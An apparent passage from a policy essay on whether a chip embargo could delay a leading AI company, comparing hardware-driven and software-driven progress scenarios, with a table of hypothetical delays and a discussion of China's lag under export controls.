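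The historical record is weak evidence that AI companies need more chips to keep making progress. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes mainly to larger supercomputers. But while companies could still buy more chips, they had little reason to find out how well they could do without them. The efficiency gains of those years don't show what software could achieve on its own either, because researchers were testing their ideas on ever larger machines.

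The disagreement matters because how long an embargo delays the leader depends on which side is right. For example, suppose the leader needs ten times its present effective compute, which is its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently its software uses them. Its number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year until deliveries stop. The yearly software gains are hypothetical.

| Yearly software gain | Time to the goal without an embargo | Time with an embargo | Delay |
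|---|---|---|---|
| 3×, falling to 1.5× when new chips stop | 14 months | 68 months | 54 months |
| 3× with or without new chips | 14 months | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10× with or without new chips | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |

If the sceptics are right, an embargo could provide more than four years, enough time to negotiate and build a system of inspections. If software can advance tenfold a year on existing chips, the embargo provides only three months, too little for any supplier to risk American retaliation.

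The gap between the two views widens for more distant goals because small differences compound. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each later doubling takes 20 percent more time, ten take 13 years. Automated researchers make the faster outcome more likely, but chips are scarce and researchers probably find the easiest improvements first, which both favor the slower one.

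Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored above the trend on Epoch AI's combined index of model abilities. They mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but call the score "just one data point". Anthropic was also adding chips very quickly at the time, so we can't tell from the score how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from more hardware.

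China is the closest real test of how much a chip shortage slows AI development. Its companies have had far less compute than American ones for years, yet in June 2026 Barczentewicz judged its best freely available model to be only five or six months behind. This is evidence that a chip shortage does less harm than the gap in compute suggests. But Chinese companies can learn what is possible, and often how to do it, from American models and published methods. A leader cut off from new chips would have nobody ahead of it to learn from, so an embargo might slow it more than export controls have slowed China.

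Suppliers would have to decide whether to withhold new chips before anyone knew whether AI could improve itself on existing ones. If they waited for proof that it could, withholding new chips would no longer work. Only threats to the installed stock, such as the kill switches that Forethought proposed, would still give them leverage.
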